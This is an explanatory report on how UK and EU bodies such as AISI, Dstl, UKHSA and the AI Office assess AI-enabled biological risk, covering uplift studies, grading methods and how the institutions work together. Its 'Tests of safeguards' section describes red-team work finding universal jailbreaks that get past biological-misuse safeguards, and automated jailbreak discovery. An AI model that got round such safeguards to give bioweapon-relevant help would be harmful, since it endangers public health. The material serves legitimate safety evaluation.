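# How health security agencies and AI safety institutes in Britain and the EU coordinate on AI-enabled biological risk

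## The risk and the institutions that share it

AI-enabled biological risk is the possibility that an advanced AI model will help someone cause a disease outbreak or release a toxin, deliberately or by mistake. Britain and the European Union have both set up specialist AI bodies to examine such models. Older health and defence organisations, which already had other work, hold most of the knowledge of pathogens and most of the means to respond when people fall ill.

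Six institutions matter most. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) works on defence against chemical and biological weapons, and the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) detects and responds to infectious disease. In the EU, the AI Office supervises the companies that make general-purpose AI models, the Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA) secures vaccines and other medical supplies, and the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) monitors and assesses infectious disease. They need to coordinate because a worrying test result is of little use until it reaches people who understand the biology and people with the authority to act.

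### How a general AI model could raise the risk

A general AI model is trained on a vast amount of text and will answer questions on almost any subject, including microbiology. The simplest help it could give a would-be attacker is knowledge. Much of the relevant science is already public, but it is scattered across papers that take years of training to understand. A model can gather it and explain it at whatever level the reader needs. A determined person could do some of this with a search engine, so evaluators focus more on "uplift" than on whether a model can supply a dangerous fact. Uplift is how much better people do a task with the model than with other tools, such as internet search.

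A model can also help with planning. A novice often does not know what stages a biological project involves or which of them will take months. A model can lay out the whole project and revise the plan as circumstances change. Experiments fail all the time, even for professionals, and this is when a beginner is at the greatest disadvantage. Published papers rarely explain failures, and scientists mostly learn to recognise them by working beside someone more experienced. A model that can suggest what went wrong from a description of a failed experiment can partly replace that colleague.

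Newer models also work as agents, carrying out tasks with other software instead of only answering questions. Such a model could operate a specialised biological model (one trained on biological data, for example to design proteins) for a user who could not run it alone.

British officials have described the danger cautiously. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), which announced a new non-profit organisation to apply AI to biological defence, warns that increasingly capable systems "could lower barriers to harmful activity". The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report on the plan for biological threats that ministers adopted in 2023, says more firmly that recent advances already give more people the skills and knowledge for high-risk research, at low cost. That passage covers AI, the synthesis of genetic material and laboratory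 robots together, so it is weak evidence about general AI models alone.

A common objection is that information was never the main obstacle to an attack, because an attacker still needs materials, equipment, somewhere to work and practical skill. This is a good objection when a model only recites facts, but it is weaker when the model can troubleshoot, since people gain practical skill partly by having someone point out their mistakes. AISI uses tests to try to measure how much this ability weakens the objection.

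The same abilities are useful in medicine, so blunt restrictions would also hinder medical research. The UK government's progress report credits a team at the University of Cambridge with the first vaccine designed entirely by AI, which targets whole families of viruses. A model that refused to discuss virology at all would be safer in one respect but useless to that team.

### Why judging the risk takes two kinds of expertise

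Suppose a model produces a long, fluent answer to a question about laboratory work. An AI specialist can establish whether the model gives that answer reliably, whether asking differently gets a better one, and whether the model's safeguards (refusals, filters, account checks) would normally block it, but may not know whether the answer is right. A virologist might see at once that one step would fail, that the information is in any undergraduate manual, or that the answer solves a problem that has held up trained teams, while a lay reader could not tell these cases apart.

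A virologist working alone who gets one refusal from a model, or who uses it without the tools a more skilled user would attach, could reasonably conclude that it is harmless. That conclusion could be wrong, because a model's abilities depend heavily on how people use it, and drawing them out is a skill separate from virology.

Neither specialist can judge from the answer alone how much it matters. Help with one stage of a project changes little if almost everyone would fail at a later stage. Working out which stages are the real obstacles requires knowledge of past weapons programmes and of what hostile groups are currently trying to do, and governments keep much of that secret.

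### Natural, accidental and deliberate threats

The UK government's progress report divides biological threats into three kinds. Natural threats include drug-resistant bacteria and infections that pass from animals to people. Accidental threats come from laboratory leaks, a risk that grows as more laboratories handle dangerous pathogens. Deliberate threats come from states or other groups that develop or use biological weapons. Discussion of AI tends to concentrate on deliberate threats. The report also names accidental misuse, which is reasonable because some well-meaning beginners will make mistakes when a tool lets them attempt advanced work.

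Public health agencies developed to deal with natural disease, but much of their work applies whatever the cause. Hospitals treat patients and laboratories sequence samples in the same way whether a virus came from an animal or a lab. Responsibility for prevention, however, depends on the cause. Under the British strategy, UKHSA leads on disease surveillance, the rapid supply of diagnostic tests and public information, and shares responsibility for developing vaccines and treatments within 100 days. The Counter-Proliferation and Arms Control Centre, a cross-government unit, is responsible for stopping states and groups from acquiring biological weapons, while the Ministry of Defence is responsible for microbial forensics (tracing where a pathogen came from).

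The UK government's *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition Slides* (2026) describe a pandemic and a malicious chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack as two of the top catastrophic risks in the national risk register. A test result about an AI model does not fit neatly into either category, because it arrives before there is a patient, a sample or a suspect to prompt a health agency or police force to act, as would normally happen.

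### The British institutions

**AISI** began with a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, how quickly their systems were improving. Sunak announced the institute that November at an international summit at Bletchley Park. By summer 2026 it had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to the annual accounts of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (New York Times, 2026) put its staff at roughly 100 and its government backing at £360 million. In October 2026 HM Treasury added £120 million for testing, research and developing technical standards (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

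The AI Security Institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports that DSIT said the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, and that it created a team on criminal misuse at the same time. The change came amid complaints that the government was losing interest in AI safety. It made little practical difference for biological risk, because biological weapons were on the institute's agenda under both names.

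On 22 July 2026 the Prime Minister announced the break-up of DSIT, AISI's parent department. AISI moves to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government, according to *Machinery of Government changes*, the UK government's fact sheet on the reorganisation. (AISI's website still named DSIT as its parent at the end of November.) The move puts the institute nearer the centre of power. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the minister now has a seat at the cabinet table. *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (Cabinet Office, 2026) announced that the new vice-chair would also be security adviser to the AI Taskforce, a new unit that drives the government's AI strategy. AISI's directors can also write directly to the Prime Minister, as de Zoete and Burnikell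 did in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is close to the Prime Minister but has no legal powers. It tests models and gives advice, but it cannot make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that in autumn 2026 the White House asked American developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it does not want to impose requirements on developers and offers its expertise to a shared effort on standards.

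**Dstl**, the Ministry of Defence's research agency, was formed in 2001 from the part of an earlier defence research body that the government did not privatise. Dstl's *From bomb‑proof pants to laser weapons* (2026) gives a staff of around 4,800 at two sites, Porton Down in Wiltshire and Portsdown Hill in Hampshire. Most of them don't work on biology, since the agency also builds lasers and tests drones. Its chemical and biological scientists identified the nerve agent used in the 2018 Salisbury attack within days, and the government has promised £580 million for Porton Down as part of a network of national biosecurity centres. Dstl analyses and advises, and it lists AI among its specialisms. It therefore has both biological and AI expertise, but it describes its AI work in terms of defence and national security, not the testing of commercial models.

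The government formed **UKHSA** in 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, from the health-protection side of Public Health England, the national test-and-trace service and a centre that analysed outbreak data. Its remit covers infection as well as chemical, radiological and environmental hazards (UKHSA, 2025). It is an executive agency of the Department of Health and Social Care. Most of its work covers only England, because health protection is largely devolved, but it has some duties for the whole United Kingdom (UKHSA, 2026). Ministers set its priorities each year by letter. *Letter from Ashley Dalton MP to Professor Susan Hopkins, UKHSA Chief Executive* (Dalton, 2025) lists its lasting capabilities as scientific expertise, data and analysis, surveillance and operational response. UKHSA therefore advises on and responds to health threats, but has no authority over software.

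### The EU institutions

The **AI Office** is a regulator within the European Commission, which set it up in early 2024 to help carry out the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, demand information and corrective measures from their makers, and apply sanctions. The office has more than 125 staff in six units, according to the Commission's *European AI Office*. One unit covers AI safety, while others promote robotics research or the use of AI in industry, so only some of the staff deal with dangerous capabilities.

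**HERA** is also part of the Commission, which created it in September 2021 after the scramble for vaccines and protective equipment early in the pandemic. It prepares for health emergencies and buys medical countermeasures (vaccines, treatments, diagnostics and protective equipment). It has considered deliberate attacks almost from the start, and its 2022 list of priority threats included CBRN agents alongside pandemic viruses and drug-resistant infections. It has no role in supervising AI companies.

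**ECDC** is a separate EU agency near Stockholm. The EU founded it in 2004, after the SARS outbreak, and it opened the following year. Its director answers to a management board of representatives from the member states, the European Parliament and the Commission. ECDC gathers data on infectious disease from national authorities, assesses threats and advises. National governments decide what to do, such as whether to close a school or start a vaccination campaign.

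Only one of the six has legal power over the companies that build the models:

| Institution | Founded | Answers to | Main role | Power over AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 2023 | Cabinet Office | Tests models and advises | None |
| Dstl | 2001 | Ministry of Defence | Analyses chemical and biological threats and advises | None |
| UKHSA | 2021 | Department of Health and Social Care | Monitors disease, advises and responds | None |
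| AI Office | 2024 | European Commission | Regulates | Evaluations, demands for information and measures, sanctions |
| HERA | 2021 | European Commission | Secures medical countermeasures | None |
| ECDC | 2004 | Management board | Monitors disease and advises | None |

### A hypothetical case

Imagine that a developer has finished a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, and plans to release it in Britain and the EU on the same day, a month from now. The company has given AISI early access. AISI's tests show that people with no scientific training do much better at laboratory work on viruses with the model than with internet search. Nobody has misused the model or fallen ill.

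AISI and the developer would learn of this first, because the institute shares its findings with the companies concerned. The New York Times reports that AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. The newspaper did not name the agencies, so UKHSA may or may not be among them. In Brussels, the AI Office could question the developer, but it would first need a reason to do so.

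AISI can judge whether the tests were sound and whether better safeguards would remove the problem. But it needs virus experts at Porton Down, UKHSA or ECDC to judge whether the work the volunteers managed is a real obstacle for someone who intends harm, and intelligence officers to say whether anyone is trying.

The developer can act fastest, by delaying the release, strengthening the safeguards or limiting who may use the model. If it declined, AISI could not overrule it. Ministers could press the company in private or in public, and Narayan promised in October 2026 to "legislate wherever necessary", but Parliament would struggle to pass a law within the month. It is also unclear which minister should lead, because the progress report of 14 July 2026 made DSIT responsible for Britain's standing in responsible innovation and the Prime Minister announced the end of DSIT eight days later.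 The AI Office could demand changes and threaten sanctions if it knew about the problem. UKHSA and HERA could watch more closely for unusual infections and bring forward work on tests and vaccines. Those steps would reduce the harm from an attack but would not change the model, and most take far longer than a month.

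## How the AI Security Institute tests models for biological risk

A finding about untrained people in a laboratory, like the one in the hypothetical case, is slow and expensive to obtain. Researchers must recruit volunteers, equip a laboratory and wait weeks for results, and the developer may have released another model by then. AISI has run several such studies, but to keep pace it relies on cheaper tests: sets of questions, written plans, and tasks that a model carries out entirely on a computer. It also tests whether safeguards hold.

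In December 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the first public account of trends in its test results. The report gives aggregate scores, does not name models or developers, and withholds details of the riskiest tasks. AISI said that regular editions would follow, but its list of posts, *Updates on AISI's work*, included none as of 17 November 2026. The list includes cyber tests of much newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra, but no biology scores for them. The best public figures are therefore about a year old and probably understate what current models can do.

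### Questions with expert-written marking guidance

AISI's simplest biology test is a set of more than 280 open-ended questions on experimental design, laboratory technique, the output of scientific software and general knowledge. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen explain in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that AISI prefers open-ended questions because a model can answer a multiple-choice question by ruling out the wrong options. AISI writes marking guidance for each question, then tries out the question and guidance on people or AI systems two or three times to remove ambiguity. The model usually answers each question five times, and AISI averages the marks.

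Another language model marks the answers, because paying scientists to read them all would cost too much. Scientists, typically with PhDs, check its marking. When a new system is much stronger than earlier ones, or comes from an unfamiliar family of models, they mark about 50 of its answers on each question set, and AISI compares their grades with the automated ones. AISI measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Its finished question sets usually score between 0.75 and 0.90, which is good enough to compare models, though the grade on any single answer could still be wrong.

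Human experts scored 38% on the biology questions. Models first beat them in early 2024, and the Trends Report puts the best score in 2025 at about 1.6 times theirs, or about 61%. On questions about experiments that have gone wrong, the experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 1.9 times as much, or about 83%. AISI also has a version with photographs, based on problems a beginner would meet in the lab. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on its three tasks, and in mid-2025 a model beat them on two of the three for the first time.

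A model that outscores AISI's human experts might not outscore a team of working virologists. AISI's experts were PhD holders in relevant subjects or "equivalent professionals", such as someone with at least four years in biosecurity policy, who may never have grown a virus. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found that some paid participants typed a short wrong answer and moved on when a question looked too hard, which would lower the human score.

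A virologist needs to check the marking guidance for a virology question, and a weapons specialist needs to judge whether the question matters, since a model may know an obscure fact that no attacker would need. The AI Security Institute argues that state testers have an advantage here because they can build national security information into their tests. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen advise testers to agree in advance, with the officials who will use the result, on the human score a model would have to beat to cause concern.

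Even a very good exam result does not show that a model could guide someone through a project lasting weeks.

### Written plans

The AI Security Institute (AISI) asks models for complete instructions. Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink illustrate the method in *Long-Form Tasks* with a harmless example, genetically engineering a petunia to resist a pesticide without letting the change spread to other plants. A perfect answer would take a human expert several hours to write. Specialists draw up a marking scheme from 0 to 10, in which each score requires everything the lower scores require. A plan that scores below five lacks something essential and would fail. AISI calls plans that score five or above "feasible". A language model scores each plan ten times, and AISI takes the median. Two human experts then check five of the feasible plans for each task.

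In the petunia test, the automated grader rated 86% of the plans from OpenAI's o1-preview as feasible. When experts checked a small sample of passing plans from several models, they marked down more than 70% of them, mainly because the grading scheme required a plan to name a particular component and the automated grader had accepted a generic description. Pencharz and colleagues leave open whether that requirement was too strict, but the share of plans rated feasible depends heavily on how much detail a few specialists decide to ask for. For a plan involving viruses, a virologist who has done the procedure needs to make that decision.

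According to the Trends Report, models first produced feasible plans for sensitive laboratory procedures in late 2024, and a year later they did so consistently. AISI also checked some of the plans in a real laboratory, though it does not say how many. These checks are much better evidence than scores alone.

Models look less impressive on real working problems. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar and Singhal, 2026) collected 149 cases in which scientists had modified a published procedure for their own experiment, and asked nine models to make the changes. Claude Opus 5 came first with 59.2% of the marks, and the others scored between 34% and 47%. Sivakumar and Singhal both work at Benchling, a laboratory software company. Scientists routinely adapt procedures, and a model that does this badly may write a plan that is sound in general but wrong for its user's laboratory.

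AISI has also graded plans written by people. It asked non-experts to plan the recovery of a virus in the laboratory, giving one group frontier models and another only the internet. The people with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Even 2.8 would be a large effect. But odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so the people with models were less than 4.7 times as likely to write a feasible plan.

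### How to read an uplift figure

Suppose that 200 beginners attempt two tasks, half of them with a model and half with internet search alone. These numbers are made up:

| Task | Succeed with internet | Succeed with model | Ratio of chances | Difference | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 2 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 3.0 | 4 percentage points | 3.1 |
| Easier | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.5 | 20 percentage points | 2.25 |

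With the model's help, the number of people who succeeded at the hard task tripled, from two in a hundred to six. Successes on the easier task rose by only half, but that meant 20 more people, from 40 in a hundred to 60. Both the relative and the absolute increase are valid measures. If the hard task is the last real obstacle to a weapon, its four extra successes could matter far more than 20 extra successes at something routine. A weapons specialist has to judge whether the task is such an obstacle, and a public health scientist has to estimate how much harm a single success could do. The result for the hard task is also less certain, because a difference between two people and six could easily be due to chance.

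The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. For the internet group on the easier task, that is 40 divided by 60, or 0.67. The ratio of odds is almost the same as the ratio of chances when success is rare, but noticeably larger when success is common.

AISI published the odds ratio of 4.7 without the two groups' success rates, so outsiders cannot work out how much more likely the model group was to succeed. If 5% of the internet group wrote feasible plans, then about 20% of the model group did, which is four times the rate. If 50% of the internet group did, then about 82% of the model group did, which is 1.6 times the rate. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that models make success "almost five times more likely", which would be roughly right only if very few people in the internet group succeeded.

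### Tasks for AI agents

In agent tests, AISI gives a model web search and biological software and lets it do some of the work itself, rather than only write a plan for someone else to carry out. AISI's published example is the design of a plasmid, a ring of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. In the easier version, AISI specifies which entries the model should fetch from an online genome database. In the harder version, the model must work out what it needs. Marking this takes less judgement than marking a written plan, because a retrieved sequence is either right or wrong.

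By the end of 2025, models scored 100% on the easier version and were improving on the harder one. They still could not reliably design a plasmid from start to finish, and a common failure was putting the pieces together in the wrong order. Even so, the AI Security Institute thinks AI help might cut this kind of design work from weeks to days. The benefit probably goes mostly to people with some training, who are more likely than novices to spot a misplaced piece and correct it.

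*How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, by the American biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, describes a similar pattern. SecureBio compared AI agents with biologists who had a PhD, at least a year of experience in molecular biology and two years of coding experience. Frontier models matched or beat the biologists on tasks that follow well-documented procedures, but results were mixed on tasks that required biological creativity.

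These tests produce a design in a computer file. A virologist or molecular biologist would have to judge whether the design would work in a living cell, and a weapons specialist would have to judge whether design was ever the step that held attackers back. More recently, the AI Security Institute has studied specialised biological models. In October 2026 it published a test of whether coding agents can rebuild such models from limited published information, which matters for any attempt to control who may use the models.

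### Laboratory studies with novices

Pencharz and colleagues call the human uplift study the "gold standard". One group gets a model, another gets only the internet, and both have the same amount of time to do the same task. When the task is done in a laboratory, success does not depend on a grader's judgement of written work.

AISI has published very little from its own laboratory studies. The Trends Report gives two findings: novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a language model, and those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. (In a wet lab, people handle cells, chemicals and other physical materials.) The report gives no number of participants and no success rates. Without the success rate for people using only the internet, readers can't tell from the first finding whether the model improved novices' chances, because some might have succeeded without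 it. The second could mean that the model helped, or that the keenest volunteers asked more questions and worked harder.

AISI said in December 2025 that it aimed to release more of this research, but its list of posts to mid-November 2026 includes no laboratory study in biology. More has been published on cyber security, including RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, which describes a randomised trial that AISI commissioned, with 157 participants. Biology may call for more secrecy, but publishing only the success rates would help an attacker very little.

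The best public evidence comes from an American trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The research organisation Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The Frontier Model Forum (an industry body for AI developers), Sentinel Bio (which funds biosecurity work) and the Packard Foundation funded it. Alex Anwyl-Irvine, a contributor to AISI's Trends Report, sat on the trial's advisory board.

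The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, the volunteers attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone, using low-risk materials, on five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors did not know which group had produced the samples.

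Four of the 77 people in the model group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%), who had no models. The clearest sign that models helped was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded and 55.3% of the internet group did, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner.

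Hong and colleagues then divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps and found that the model group did better on 21. Pooling the data, they estimated that a model multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a lower chance of success with the model) to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

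The models may have made a difference despite the core result. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that a large effect is unlikely and that there are signs of a small one. That seems right for the models of mid-2025, provided "large" means well above a doubling. Public health scientists routinely deal with rare outcomes, dropouts and wide margins of error, so they could help to interpret a trial like this even if they knew little about AI.

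The trial also casts some doubt on AISI's second finding, because Hong and colleagues found no link between heavy use of the models and success at growing cells.

### Why written and hands-on results differ

Models of the same generation appear far more useful for tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

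This study has its own weaknesses. One group had only ten participants and the other had 47. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question while the novices had ample time, which may make the novices look better by comparison. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary written with AI help, gives the novices' underlying accuracy as 5% without models and 17% with them. If those figures are right, the novices with models still got most answers wrong. The ratio of the two figures is about 3.4, so the published 4.16 presumably comes from a statistical model rather than simple division.

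Still, the contrast between the two studies is too large for these flaws alone to explain, and Hong and colleagues' records of what people did suggest several causes. A beginner often cannot tell when a model is wrong. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and materials. People with models sent in their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but their requests were correct about as often. A mistake that would lose a mark in an exam can waste a week in a laboratory, and the person may never find out which step was to blame.

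Some skills, such as handling things cleanly and recognising healthy cells, are also hard to put into words, which may explain why both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, people with models found them less helpful, while people without them grew more convinced that a model would have helped.

Many participants also didn't make full use of the models. Four in ten never uploaded a photograph for a model to analyse. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone on the computer-based tasks often scored higher than novices using them. The trials may therefore understate what more experienced users could achieve.

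One very hard stage can hide improvements at the others. Suppose a model raises success at the first stage of a project from 55% to 69%, but only one person in ten gets through the second stage with or without it. Overall success rises from 5.5% to 6.9%, a difference that a trial with 153 people would almost certainly fail to detect. A later model that helped with the second stage could raise overall success quickly. A virologist who has trained students will have a good idea of where beginners get stuck, but a weapons specialist would need to judge whether a hostile group would consist of beginners.

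Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results of their hands-on trial as an upper limit on the risk, and the models tested are now well over a year old. However, the organisers supplied the equipment and materials, which made the task easier than it would be for a real attacker. Pencharz and colleagues had already said in 2024 that it was unclear whether marks for written plans predict success in a laboratory. The 2026 trials give good reason to treat AISI's 4.7 as a finding about planning only.

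### Tests of safeguards

A model that is able to help an attacker may still refuse to do so. AISI's specialists test these refusals by playing the attacker and trying to get answers that the developer's rules forbid. They look especially for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that works on many forbidden requests, and have found one for every system they have tested. The answers they get this way are nearly as accurate as those from a similar model with no safeguards.

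Bypassing AI systems' safeguards now takes more effort. The AI Security Institute (AISI) compares two leading systems released six months apart. For the first, an expert needed ten minutes to find a method that worked on 98% of requests about biological misuse. For the second, the expert needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the method worked on 89%. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer.

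Those two systems do not represent the whole market. Biological misuse is one of the risks that companies guard against most heavily, and AISI found that basic, widely available methods still get past the safeguards of some very recent systems. It has seen much less progress in safeguarding open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. The number of hours experts need to find a jailbreak may also become a poor measure of protection, because in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. In Zhang and colleagues' study, nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information despite the safeguards, though this was their own impression and they used models from 2025.

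The percentages measure only whether the model answered, and a virologist would have to judge the quality of the answers. AISI sometimes tests a version with different safeguards from the public one, so a result may not apply to the released product.

In deciding which requests a model should refuse, a weapons specialist can identify the help that would matter most to an attacker, and a public health scientist can identify the refusals that would slow a laboratory investigating an outbreak. AISI's comparison of the two systems counts only the harmful requests that got through, so it does not measure how often the stronger safeguards refuse legitimate requests.

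## How Porton Down and UKHSA expertise reaches the AI Security Institute

AISI needs experts on pathogens or weapons at almost every stage of its testing. The British government employs many, but a lot of them work for Dstl or UKHSA, which answer to different ministers from AISI.

AISI could draw on expertise from Porton Down and UKHSA by hiring or borrowing specialists, asking outside experts to review its tests, commissioning laboratory experiments, reading other organisations' threat assessments, or receiving secret briefings. It has described its hiring in some detail. Ministers have confirmed that it works with Dstl, without giving the terms. There is almost no public evidence that it works with UKHSA. The two may rarely deal with each other, or their dealings may simply not have been written about.

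Porton Down is a site, not an organisation. *Project Andromeda* (Warsight, 2026) notes that both UKHSA and Dstl have staff there, so a scientist "from Porton Down" may work on either public health or defence.

### The specialists AISI employs

The fullest public description of AISI's chemical and biological team, Chem-Bio, is in the institute's job advertisement *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, which closed on 6 September 2026. The team includes virologists, bacteriologists, machine-learning researchers, software engineers, behavioural scientists, biosecurity experts and people with long experience of chemical and biological policy. AISI does not say how many of each, but the whole institute has only about 100 staff, so there are probably no more than a handful of virologists.

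The new virologist would work alongside the AI researchers, help design tests and marking schemes, and distinguish scientifically meaningful answers from those that only sound plausible. Applicants need a PhD in a relevant field or equivalent practical experience. AISI lists clinical or laboratory experience in virology as desirable but not essential, which is a little surprising because the hardest question about its results is whether success in written tests carries over to laboratory work. Most people with a virology PhD will have spent years in a laboratory, but some work entirely on computers.

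At the same time, the AI Security Institute advertised for a *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* to study specialised biological models. Applicants must have worked directly with such models and know enough biology to judge whether a test of one is scientifically valid.

Both advertisements list experience in or with Dstl, the Ministry of Defence, the Department of Health and Social Care or UKHSA as an advantage. The same list includes universities, AI companies and biotechnology firms, so it is evidence of what AISI values, but not that anyone has moved to AISI from these organisations. A former Dstl scientist would bring judgement and useful contacts, but would not automatically keep access to Dstl's current secret work.

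Recruits must pass a Security Check and then Developed Vetting, which is for people who regularly see top secret material. AISI tells applicants that they should normally have lived in Britain for five years for the Security Check and around ten for Developed Vetting. A team with this clearance can discuss weapons programmes with the people who study them, but the residency requirement will make it hard for AISI to hire an excellent virologist who moved to Britain four years ago.

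AISI said in the same advertisements that the team would "hugely scale" its biological tests over the next twelve months and work more closely with the security services and the drug industry.

### What ministers have said about Dstl and UKHSA

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, made the clearest public statement about Dstl in a letter of 24 February 2025 to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that AISI's scientists "collaborate closely" with Dstl to assess the dual-use scientific capabilities of advanced AI, which could serve either beneficial or harmful research (Kyle, 2025).

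It is not clear how long this had been going on. Ten days earlier, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* had announced that AISI "will also partner" with Dstl. On the day of the letter, Kyle (2025) also used the future tense in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament. Kyle did not say how many Dstl scientists were involved, who paid for their time, or whether they saw AISI's results before the developers did. None of the three documents mentions UKHSA.

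Later statements are vaguer. When an MP asked whether the government had set thresholds for dangerous weapons-related abilities in AI models, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that AISI works with "a broad range of experts". Narayan added that the risks from biological and other such weapons are managed by the Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence, which includes Dstl. Narayan did not list the health department, which suggests that ministers treat AI-enabled biological risk mainly as a weapons problem.

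The government's annual reports on biological security do not explain how Dstl and UKHSA expertise reaches AISI. The *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report* (2025) describes a British "standing capability" to test how AI could assist chemical and biological misuse, but does not identify who supplies the biological expertise. In July 2026 the government described the work of Dstl and UKHSA at length, but mentioned AISI only for its Frontier AI Trends Report and did not connect AISI to either agency. It warned, however, that it had left out some work for national security reasons.

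A few web and news searches found no memorandum, contract or other agreement between AISI and either Dstl or UKHSA. The searches did not cover government contract registers or the organisations' annual reports, so an agreement could still be on the public record.

AISI and its partners do announce other agreements. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) announced a research memorandum between AISI and Google DeepMind. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) summarises one with Australia. Government Technology's *UK & Australia agree MoU on AI security risks* reports that the Australian memorandum also prepares the way for staff exchanges. Still, two parts of the same government can work together for years through emails and meetings, so the lack of a published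 agreement with Dstl is only weak evidence that the relationship is informal.

Dstl and UKHSA have a more formal relationship with each other. Jarvis (2025), in *Disease Control*, told Parliament that a new network of biosecurity centres would "strengthen and formalise" their existing collaboration with each other and the Animal and Plant Health Agency. AISI is not one of the centres. A joint initiative of October 2026 brings the same three agencies together with a new AI Biosecurity Lab, but the Cabinet Office mentions AISI only as a model for how to run the lab. UKHSA's advice might reach AISI through Dstl, but this is a guess.

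### Secondments, reviewers and laboratories

A secondment would let a Dstl or UKHSA scientist work at the AI Security Institute (AISI) for a year or two and then return to their own agency. AISI seems to accept secondees in general. The public evidence is a footnote in its job advertisements, where it warns that benefits may differ for people who join through arrangements "such as secondments". It is unknown whether any have come from Porton Down.

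There is better evidence that outside experts review AISI's tests. Its virologist's duties include working out what expert review a test needs, and scientists already check samples of the automated marking. AISI has given these scientists' qualifications but not their employers. Kyle's words about assessing dual-use capabilities could equally mean that Dstl staff mark answers or advise on which tasks matter, or that Dstl runs its own tests and compares results with AISI.

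AISI must also have access to a laboratory, since it has studied novices doing laboratory work and tested some of the plans that models wrote. It offers recruits an office in central London and does not mention a laboratory. Its advertisement for a biological-models specialist lists "external wet-lab collaborations" as one way to check computational results by experiment. Dstl and UKHSA have suitable laboratories, but so do universities and private contractors, and no public evidence links AISI's studies to Dstl or UKHSA.

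### Threat assessments and secret briefings

AISI needs information about attackers, such as who wants a biological weapon and how skilled they are. By 2025 the UK government had created an "all source" assessment of chemical, biological and radiological threats, which combines every kind of intelligence to help departments make policy together. AISI would be an obvious reader, though the government has not said who receives it.

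UKHSA (2024) told its advisory board that its intelligence analysts had assessed how AI might threaten health security over the following twelve months, using expert opinion, published research and reports at various levels of secrecy. They identified four areas of risk: bias and health inequality, loss of trust in government and health bodies, false health information, and malicious use. They suggested, among other things, more contact with national security organisations about malicious actors and work with a specialist DSIT team on false information. They did not mention AISI, which was also part of DSIT and already studying malicious use.

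The analysts updated this work within a year. UKHSA (2025) said they had prepared the new version "in conjunction with colleagues across government", and gave it to the board as an annex that does not appear with the public paper. Those colleagues may have included AISI staff, which would be the best evidence of a working link between the two organisations, but UKHSA did not name them.

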